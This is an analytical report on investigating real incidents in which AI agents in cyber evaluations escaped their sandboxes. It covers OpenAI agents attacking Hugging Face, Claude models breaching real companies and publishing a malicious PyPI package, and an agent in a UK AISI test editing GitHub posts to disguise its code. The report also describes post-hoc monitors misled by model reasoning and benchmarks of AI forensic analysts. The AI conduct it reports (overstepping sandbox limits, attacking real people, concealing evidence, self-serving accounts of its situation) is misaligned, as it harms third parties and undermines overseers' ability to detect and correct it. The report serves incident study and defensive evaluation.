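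Outsiders have confirmed part of the story from material the agents left in public. HiddenLayer retrieved 510 files from two public repositories, covering eight and a half hours of the attack. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reconstructed more than 80,000 payloads from links the agents had created with a link-shortening service. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched material from its own investigation, but it hadn't known about the list of links, which had stayed online for over two months. The 80,000 payloads can't be compared directly with the 17,600 actions, because a payload may never have run and one payload may contain many commands. These findings support the claim that the attack material is genuine, but they are much weaker evidence of how much damage the agents did, because assessing that depends on logs that only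 Hugging Face has.

The case shows that investigators can reconstruct the main route of a large AI attack from partial logs and date many of the steps to the minute. One case can't tell us how often they would fail. Attacks that nobody notices go unreported, and these agents left an unusual amount of evidence on public websites. Hugging Face also got logs from the agents' own base, which most victims could not count on. An evaluator with records from both sides would start from a better position than either company did.

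### Noisy, but not caught in time

The recovered actions average about 163 an hour over the whole attack, and 320 an hour on 11 July. HiddenLayer called the activity "extremely noisy". In the files it examined, agents had written code for the same chain of credentials at least three times, and had run one exploit against six copies of a program within six minutes, with identical results. They also guessed file names one by one when listing the folder would have shown them. HiddenLayer's impression from one day's files was that most of what the agents tried had failed, but it did not count failures across all 17,600 actions.

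HiddenLayer thought this looked like the work of one very capable attacker with a poor memory, but it also listed several agents working in parallel as a possible explanation. METR's findings make the second explanation much more likely. They also make noisiness harder to measure, because the recovered actions average only about 25 per agent across 700 agents. Each agent might look quiet even though the group was very noisy. When agents can communicate during a run, evaluators should report noise for the group as well as for each agent.

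*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and leave defenders more evidence to interpret. The extra evidence can help the attacker. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools reacted during the attack, but nobody gave the signals enough priority or put them together in time. The first notice credits AI triage with correlating the signals that revealed the compromise, so this evidently happened late. The busiest day was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

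The agents sent commands and stolen data through well-known public services, which may also have helped them avoid detection. As noze points out, these services don't trigger alarms based on a site's reputation.

OpenAI had warnings even earlier. On 27 June, a tool reported agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but decided the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an Artifactory outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July. OpenAI's report describes no further alert until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

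An evaluator who judged noisiness by OpenAI's alerts would therefore have rated the agents as silent throughout the attack. In March, the National Cyber Security Centre had judged that such attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This case supports only the first part of that judgement, because both companies had signals of the attack but people either misjudged them or didn't combine them soon enough.

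OpenAI reports that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it expanded that monitoring after the attack, so this is much like testing a detection rule on the run that prompted it. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

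## Searching stored evaluation runs for missed incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for runs where a Claude model had reached the internet from a test range that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August.

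| Model | Runs | What happened | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, then copied and altered user records | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and used credentials leaked by one of the 15 machines that installed it | July |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a real company's systems after its own target shut down | July |
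| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | August |

All seven runs took place in flag tasks built by Irregular, a company that makes evaluations for Anthropic. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it open, and neither company noticed. Anthropic identified the first three incidents within a day of starting its review. The two victim organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. Without the stored transcripts, these attacks might well have stayed unknown.

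### Why the first search missed an incident

The July review used what Anthropic calls an agentic search, in which AI agents do the searching. Anthropic said in September that it chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for an outside review by METR, and found the January incident when they scanned those transcripts.

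Anthropic doesn't explain how its search missed those transcripts. It searched the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but that list was incomplete, so reading the listed runs more carefully would not have found the missed transcripts.

An index of runs would probably have turned up the January run. The first three incidents all came from Irregular's ranges, so the obvious next step was to list every other run on those ranges, which would have included it. That takes seconds if each run's entry lists its environment, model version, dates and storage location. At a kilobyte per entry, an index of 481 million transcripts would fill about half a terabyte. Each entry should also use network records to show whether any traffic left the range, because the prompts in these runs gave wrong information about internet access.

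### A scan in two stages

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents, which are agents started by other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though this does not rule out milder ones.

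If Claude had reviewed every transcript, it would have read 52 times as many. But the second stage can't catch incidents that the first stage filters out. If the first stage catches a share s₁ of incidents and the second catches a share s₂ of those, the whole scan catches s₁ × s₂. With made-up rates of 95% and 90%, that is 85.5%. A first stage that searches transcripts for addresses would also miss a background script that contacts an outside server without printing anything.

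Anthropic gives no miss rate for the scan. The scan found all four known incidents, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as 40%, at 95% confidence. The test also wasn't fair, because the scan's designers already knew about those four incidents.

To test the scan, staff could plant altered copies of known incidents, with different names, addresses and reasoning, and count how many it returns. This would be more useful than checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because incidents are so rare. If staff read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the share containing an incident could still be as high as 0.1%, which is about 470,000 transcripts.

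### A review that began with network traffic

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had a warning, the Tor alert on the morning of 28 July. The team soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July.

AISI then searched all 122 runs using automated scanning and manual reading by experts. Of the 19 actions it found, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

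According to the security company NeuralTrust, the material from the July exercise contains more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 per run. AISI also began checking older evaluations and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, had scanned around 40,000 past transcripts containing nearly four million messages, or about 100 per transcript. If both counts are right, the July runs averaged about 17 times as many messages as the older ones. A scanning method that works on short transcripts may not work on runs this long, where the harmful part can begin after hundreds of routine messages.

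The traffic alert led staff to one run, and they found the other nine in the review. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, which meant a connection to GitHub wasn't suspicious by itself. Encryption would normally hide what the agent did there. Tor stood out, but the agent had used it only to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If GitHub hadn't blocked the agent, it might have continued until someone read its transcript.

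Network traffic would have been the better place to look on Anthropic's ranges, which were supposed to be sealed. Any connection to the outside meant something was wrong, whatever it contained. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs or transcripts more thoroughly. Checking the flow records after the first run could have exposed the misconfiguration months earlier.

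An evaluator with both kinds of record can search each separately and use the overlap to estimate how much both searches missed. If one search finds a incidents, the other finds b, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m.

Suppose that a traffic search finds eight incidents, a transcript search finds ten, and five incidents appear in both. The estimated total is 8 × 10 / 5 = 16. The searches found 13 different incidents between them, so about three are still missing. The formula assumes that the searches are independent. In practice, an attack that is conspicuous in one record is often conspicuous in the other, which makes the estimate too low.

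Some events in AISI's exercise are visible only by comparing runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. As in the Hugging Face attack, a single agent's transcript might not show where its access came from. Indexing outside accounts and web addresses across all runs would make these links between runs easy to find.

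The public traces were also unreliable. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that an agent can thus help create and alter the evidence about its own conduct. The stored transcript is a better source because it contains both the original text and the edit.

### Restarting a model from a stored transcript

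A transcript shows what a model did once. To find out what it would have done in slightly different circumstances, Anthropic used resampling. Researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen action, change a piece of the evidence before it, and let the model continue from there many times. In longer continuations, another model invents the results of its commands, so nothing reaches a real machine. A grading model then counts how often the harmful action occurs. The effect of the change is

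Δ = P(A | h′) − P(A | h),

where A is the action, h the original history and h′ the edited one.

For this, the researchers need the exact text that the model received at that point and access to the same version of the model.

In the July incidents, the internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the continuations. This result undermined Anthropic's earlier, cautious suggestion that newer models might behave better. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions are correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

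The same model behaved much better when researchers changed its instructions to let it end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. When they restarted it just after its target went down, it gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 model had tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

Opus 4.7 responded more to being told that access was forbidden than to further evidence that its target was real. The model had already accepted that the target was a real company, and in the unmodified transcript it went on to interact with the company's site in about 69% of continuations. With a registration record for a years-old business added, the rate was almost the same, at 67%. A banner on the site stating that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. An operator's note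 to the same effect cut the rate to zero.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Researchers restarted it just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and varied the signs that it was on the real internet.

| Evidence added to the transcript | Model wrote that the target might be real | Model continued outside its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | About 45% |
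| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but not its actions. After a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet, however, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Timing also mattered. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the transcript, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed it, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model transcripts.

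Continuations have weaknesses. The model starts with a history of its own bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. The invented command results may look artificial. Anthropic's staff also couldn't check all of the grading models' verdicts. Comparisons between edited and unedited versions are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

### Why Anthropic stopped taking the model's word

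In July, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 believed the package registry was part of the simulation. On that basis, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. The evidence for the belief was largely the model's own repeated statements. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

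The resampling results were one reason. Another was a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each command result from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%.

That comparison probably overstates the bias. In the incident, the model's prompt said it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason for doubt, and nobody had asked it to judge each result. The model's plan is a stronger reason to suspect bias. It searched for cryptocurrency and a phone number to register an email account, which is an odd requirement for a flag task, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

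Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, over a thousand actions later, the figure was near zero. It jumped to about 40% after the harness replaced the older messages with a summary. No new evidence about the internet explains the jump, so the model's answers seem to have depended partly on how much of its own earlier reasoning it could still read.

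Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 was lying, and Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. Anthropic no longer treats a model's account as enough by itself, but it still has more confidence in written reasoning and follow-up answers than in resampling or internal measurements, because researchers have more experience interpreting what a model writes.

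### AISI's replay of its own incident

In October, AISI published a similar experiment on the GitHub attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started when the model was about to submit its malicious code. They had the harness summarise the run so far, as it would in any long task, and then edited the summary. Each edit suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the model was on the real internet. The model then either continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or answered questions about the situation.

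After about four edits, Mythos 5's output described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but the model still attacked. Even with 16 edits, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%).

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one blunt sentence stopped the PyPI upload. Where the information appeared could explain the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest command result, whereas AISI's edits were in a summary of past work, and Anthropic's reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. It may also have mattered that the GitHub attack was further along when the replay began. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested these factors against each other.

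Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 justified the claim that the maintainer was simulated. It often pointed to the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains instructions for an AI coding assistant, and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants also keep this file, so its presence doesn't distinguish a human maintainer from an AI agent. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than any other model tested.

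Other models had similar problems. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends on the wording of the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between words and actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but this may be partly because it recognised that it was in an alignment test.

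Another difficulty with every replay is that a model is right when it says it is in a simulation. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had made much the same claim about being in a simulation while it was acting against real people.

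### When the reasoning misleads the reviewer

A model's false account of its situation can also mislead the software that searches its transcripts. Anthropic ran one of its offline monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the event, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

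Removing the reasoning can also make detection worse. The same monitor caught the internal research model's attack, but probably only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning. The monitor didn't flag the commands and results alone. An evaluator could have one reviewer read the whole transcript and another read it without the reasoning, then send any transcript they disagree on to a person.

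Searching for explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems would miss many runs with an attack. In AISI's replays, only 11% to 57% of such runs contained any of this reasoning, depending on the model.

Reviewers may not have the original reasoning. The Record notes that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, and a diagram from AISI's first technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), labels the quoted passage as a summary. AISI did have the full text for the October study. A summary can leave out a brief hesitation that a later investigator would want to see, so developers should keep the original even if they show evaluators only the summary.

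### Companies investigating themselves

Anthropic searched its own transcripts for attacks by its own models, and AISI investigated a test it had set up, so both had an interest in a mild conclusion. Anthropic's first account favoured the company, because a misconfigured range is less embarrassing than a misaligned model. That account went unrevised for almost six weeks.

In its much less flattering September account, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning, and that it had probably contributed by leaving some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training. It also published the PyPI transcript so that others could check the analysis. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to have volunteered all this, but outsiders still can't tell what is in the other 481 million transcripts.

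Both organisations can reply that they have involved outsiders in their reviews. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred, and permits staff to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is also giving METR its transcripts to review independently. For the GitHub attack, AISI and Anthropic did separate analyses, discussed their findings and published on the same day. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts.

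Preparing for METR's outside review exposed the gap in the July search, so the review was useful even before METR reached any conclusions. But METR can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts in eight weeks, and it can't tell from known incidents how many others a search missed. To estimate that number, an outside reviewer would need a complete index of the runs, the freedom to choose samples from it, and permission to plant test cases in the company's scan.

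## Tests of AI systems as analysts of attack records

METR found its AI analysts unreliable, but a handful of researchers could not have searched all that material without them. The host logs from one ten-hour run in the storage budget contain 180 million events, which would take a person 5.7 years to read at one event per second without stopping. The logs come to about 13.5 billion tokens, so a language model that accepts a million tokens at once could take in less than a ten-thousandth of them. An AI analyst therefore has to search, follow links and choose what to read. Benchmarks with known answers test how well it does this.

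### Early results from packets and host logs

In *CFA-Bench*, De Santis, Huang and colleagues (2025) staged 20 attacks on 13 kinds of server software and gave the packet captures to an agent running on GPT-4o. The agent had to identify the software, decide whether that version was vulnerable, name the exact published flaw, and say whether the attack had worked. The best of three agent designs identified the software in 42.3% of cases and named the flaw in 14.3%.

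GPT-4o is now far out of date, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The agent's tools also limited it. Its packet reader could extract the contents of only one packet at a time, and the agent had to stop after 50 steps, so it could open at most 50 of the 9,978 packets in the largest capture.

The scores for judging whether an attack had worked look wrong. Fifteen of the 20 attacks succeeded, so an agent that always answered "yes" would have scored 75%, but the paper reports 13.3%, 23.5% and 17.3% for the three designs. Those figures nearly match the average number of steps for each design (13.3, 23.3 and 17.3), so they may be a copying error.

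*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* tested five models from 2025 on host logs. Its benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 short recordings of attacks and ordinary activity, 26 from DARPA's OpTC dataset. The models had to tell attacks from false alarms and find lateral movement, data theft and persistence (changes that let an intruder keep access). Here are the results of the two largest models on the OpTC recordings.

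| Task | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false alarms | Gemini 2.5 Pro: found | Gemini 2.5 Pro: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an attack | 5 of 5 | 12 | 5 of 5 | 116 |
| Lateral movement | 1 of 19 | 3 | 6 of 19 | 33 |
| Persistence | 3 of 4 | 3 | 4 of 4 | 34 |
| Data theft | 2 of 2 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 22 |

In the first task, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 of 145 harmless log segments as attacks. The lateral movement results matter most for reconstruction because those steps connect one machine to the next in an intrusion. The best of the five models found only seven of the 19 lateral movement steps.

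At least four of the five models agreed on 19 of the false alarms, and in 18 of those they relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One involved a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat. DARPA had labelled this activity as ordinary. AuditBench notes that four of the 19 cases are hard to label without more context. Still, a model that depends so much on names might overlook an attacking agent that gives its files innocuous names, though AuditBench didn't test deliberate evasion.

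Converting the logs to provenance graph edges made them much smaller. One three-minute Windows recording shrank from 1.8 million lines to 3,189 edges. On recordings where the researchers could test both formats, Llama 4 Maverick did better with edges on all four tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the raw logs on three and equally well with both on the fourth. Evaluators should therefore test formats as well as models.

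### Investigating a compromised disk

In July, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 more recent models in *SecRespond*. For each of the benchmark's ten ranges, the researchers attacked a single cloud server over a network and then made a read-only copy of its disk. The agent gets this copy along with a security product's alerts, vulnerability scan and configuration checks. About 30–40% of the attack actions triggered alerts, and the rest left only changes on the disk.

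The agent writes a progress file and four reports. The reports cover the intrusion from entry to final impact, the vulnerabilities on the server, its configuration weaknesses, and a plan for repairing it. Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for grading the reports. On each checkpoint, the agent can earn three points for detection, one each for finding the problem, citing evidence, and linking the problem to the right cause. It can earn up to two more for planning a correct and complete repair. Three AI models grade each report, and the score for a range is the average across its checkpoints, as a percentage of the maximum.

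| Model | Detection | Planning | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | $8.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | $5.42 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | $1.05 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | $0.88 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.2% | 53.4% | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 72.5% | 40.7% | $38.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | $4.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | $2.48 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4% | 32.9% | $0.12 |

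Opus 4.7's lead depends on how one scores refusals. It refused every attempt at one range on safety grounds, so Wang and colleagues averaged its score over the other nine. Counting the refused range as zero would lower its detection score to 71.1% and move it from first place to eighth. Hugging Face encountered similar refusals in July and used GLM-5.2, a newer model from the same series as GLM-5.1.

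The cost of examining all 25 hosts after each of the 120 runs in the storage budget would be manageable, at about $25,000 with Opus 4.7 or $2,600 with GLM-5.1, if the hosts' snapshots took as much work to examine as SecRespond's.

Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but none of the three grading models came from Alibaba. A security expert also graded a sample of 60 checkpoints without seeing the grading models' scores, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the study, so the best current scores are probably higher.

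The models did much better at finding activity that an alert had reported. In a range where the attacker guessed an SSH password, all 23 models found a malicious scheduled job that an alert had reported, but 15 missed a malicious command in a shell startup file. Nearly every model also identified password guessing, which another alert had reported, as the entry point. The attacker had cleared the login log, and no model scored more than one point out of three for recovering other evidence of the guessing, so their correct answer seems to have rested mostly on the alert.

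### How a wrong starting point spreads

In another SecRespond range, the alerts covered only the later part of the attack. The attacker guessed a weak password for a Windows remote desktop account called "helpdesk". That account could change a system service, so the attacker made the service run a malicious script with full control of the machine. Almost every model found the script, the disguised service that the attacker installed next, and the stolen credentials, but nearly all missed how the attacker had got in. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both the weak password and the service's permissions.

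The evidence of the entry was in Windows event logs, which are binary files. The instructions suggested searching them with a tool that only extracts readable text, which may have made the logins harder to reconstruct.

Naming the wrong entry point can do more damage than leaving it blank. Suppose the attacking agent broke into the web server at 13:20 after 300 failed exploits, logged in to the file server as "backup" at 14:02, and copied the payroll file at 14:03. The same account had logged in from the backup server at 02:00 to make its nightly copy of 40,000 files. An AI analyst correctly identifies the technique as SSH with a valid password, but picks the 02:00 login as the entry point.

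| | What happened | Reconstruction from the 02:00 login |
|---|---|---|
| First machine taken over | Web server | Backup server |
| Time from entry to theft | 43 minutes | 12 hours 3 minutes |
| Files taken | Payroll file | Payroll file and 40,000 others |
| Failed exploits before entry | 300 | None |
| Likely repair | Fix the web server and remove the password from its script | Rebuild the backup server and change the password |

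The mistake leads to others because a forward trace includes everything that follows from its starting point. The nightly copy then looks like theft, and the failed exploits look like unrelated internet traffic. The repair leaves the web server open, and if someone puts the new password into the old script, the next intruder can read it there.

SecRespond's average would barely reflect such a mistake. Every checkpoint in a range counts equally, so a wrong entry point lowers the score about as much as a wrong explanation for a leftover file. A full path is also less likely to be right than any single step in it. If an analyst gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole path is right about 60% of the time.

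### Checking an AI analyst's work

Requiring a log line for each claim makes claims quicker to check and exposes invented events, but it doesn't prevent misreadings. AuditBench's prompts asked for key log lines and evidence, yet the models still shared 19 false alarms. When the researchers compared the models' reasoning on these with the logs, they found that the suspicious names did appear there. The analyst in the example could likewise cite a genuine log line for the 02:00 login. SecRespond gives a point for evidence, but it didn't compare models with and without that requirement.

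A program can check the proposed path with fixed rules, such as these:

- Every cited record exists.
- Each step starts from an account or machine that the attacker already controlled, and happens after the attacker gained it.
- Each program belongs to the login session that the analyst says started it.
- The path begins at the attacking agent's own machine, which the evaluator knows in a range.

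The 02:00 login passes the first two rules if the analyst also claims that the attacker controlled the backup server by then. It fails the third because the program that copied the payroll file descends from the shell that started at 14:02. The fourth rule would catch a missing entry point, as in the remote desktop case. A correct path could also fail if the logger dropped an event, so the checker should distinguish steps that the logs contradict from steps that they merely don't support. None of AuditBench, CFA-Bench and SecRespond tested such a checker.

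If 1% of an analyst's claims are wrong, a person who reviews a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of seeing a wrong one. The steps of the intrusion path are few and important enough that a reviewer can check them all and sample only the remaining claims.

Reviewers can also disagree. Two AuditBench researchers rated 30 of the models' explanations from 1 to 5. Their ratings were usually within a point of each other, but their agreement score was only 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

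Requiring a second AI model to confirm each finding could remove many false alarms. Across AuditBench's tasks, 350 false alarms came from only one or two of the five models. But this requirement would also discard real findings. On the OpTC recordings, the five models found seven, six, three, one and one of the 19 lateral movements, so requiring two models to agree would keep nine at most, and probably fewer. Agreement is therefore more useful for deciding what people should review first than for deciding what they can ignore.

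Wang and colleagues also gave some models a written procedure based on the work of Alibaba's incident response team. It raised Opus 4.7's detection of persistence from 68% to 88%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one range and 11 on another, possibly because the model stopped looking once it reached the end of the procedure.

### What a fair test would need

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* proposes SOC-bench, a test modelled on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. It would give AI systems only the kinds of data that security teams commonly have, including late or false alerts and incomplete logs. The systems would get no hints about how one task could help with another. Graders would score results instead of methods, and the test would not assume any particular AI technique.

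The proposed scoring is stricter about evidence than SecRespond's. In the file forensics task, a claim without a traceable record earns nothing and loses a point, and a pair of contradictory claims loses two. The paper describes a design and reports no model scores.

An evaluator would have to adapt some of SOC-bench's rules for attack runs. SOC-bench penalises a system for citing evidence from a later stage, which makes sense during a live incident, but an analyst reconstructing a finished run should be free to read the end first. In the data theft task, a list of the machines involved can be off by three, so a list with one correct machine would pass for a theft involving four.

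The existing benchmarks are also simpler than a long attack run. A SecRespond snapshot shows one server's disk at one moment, without a packet capture, a full history of the programs that ran, or an agent transcript, so it can't test whether a model can follow an intruder across a network. Every SecRespond server had been attacked, and the benchmark's checkpoints mostly reward finding known problems, so a model may lose few points for mistaking ordinary activity for part of the attack. CFA-Bench's captures contain only attack traffic. AuditBench's longest recording lasts 36 minutes, and the models it tested judged each log segment separately, so they couldn't connect steps in different segments.

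In each benchmark, researchers staged or selected fairly short attacks. None of the tests resembles a 15-hour run in which an AI agent fails thousands of times and writes new tools. Those failures would give an analyst more clues, but also more chances to credit the wrong attempt with the success.

An evaluator with complete records can build a closer test from its own runs. It can give the AI analyst the network and host records, withhold the transcript, and ask for the intrusion path. The transcript and the matched tool calls provide most of the answer key, and people can settle the steps they leave unclear.
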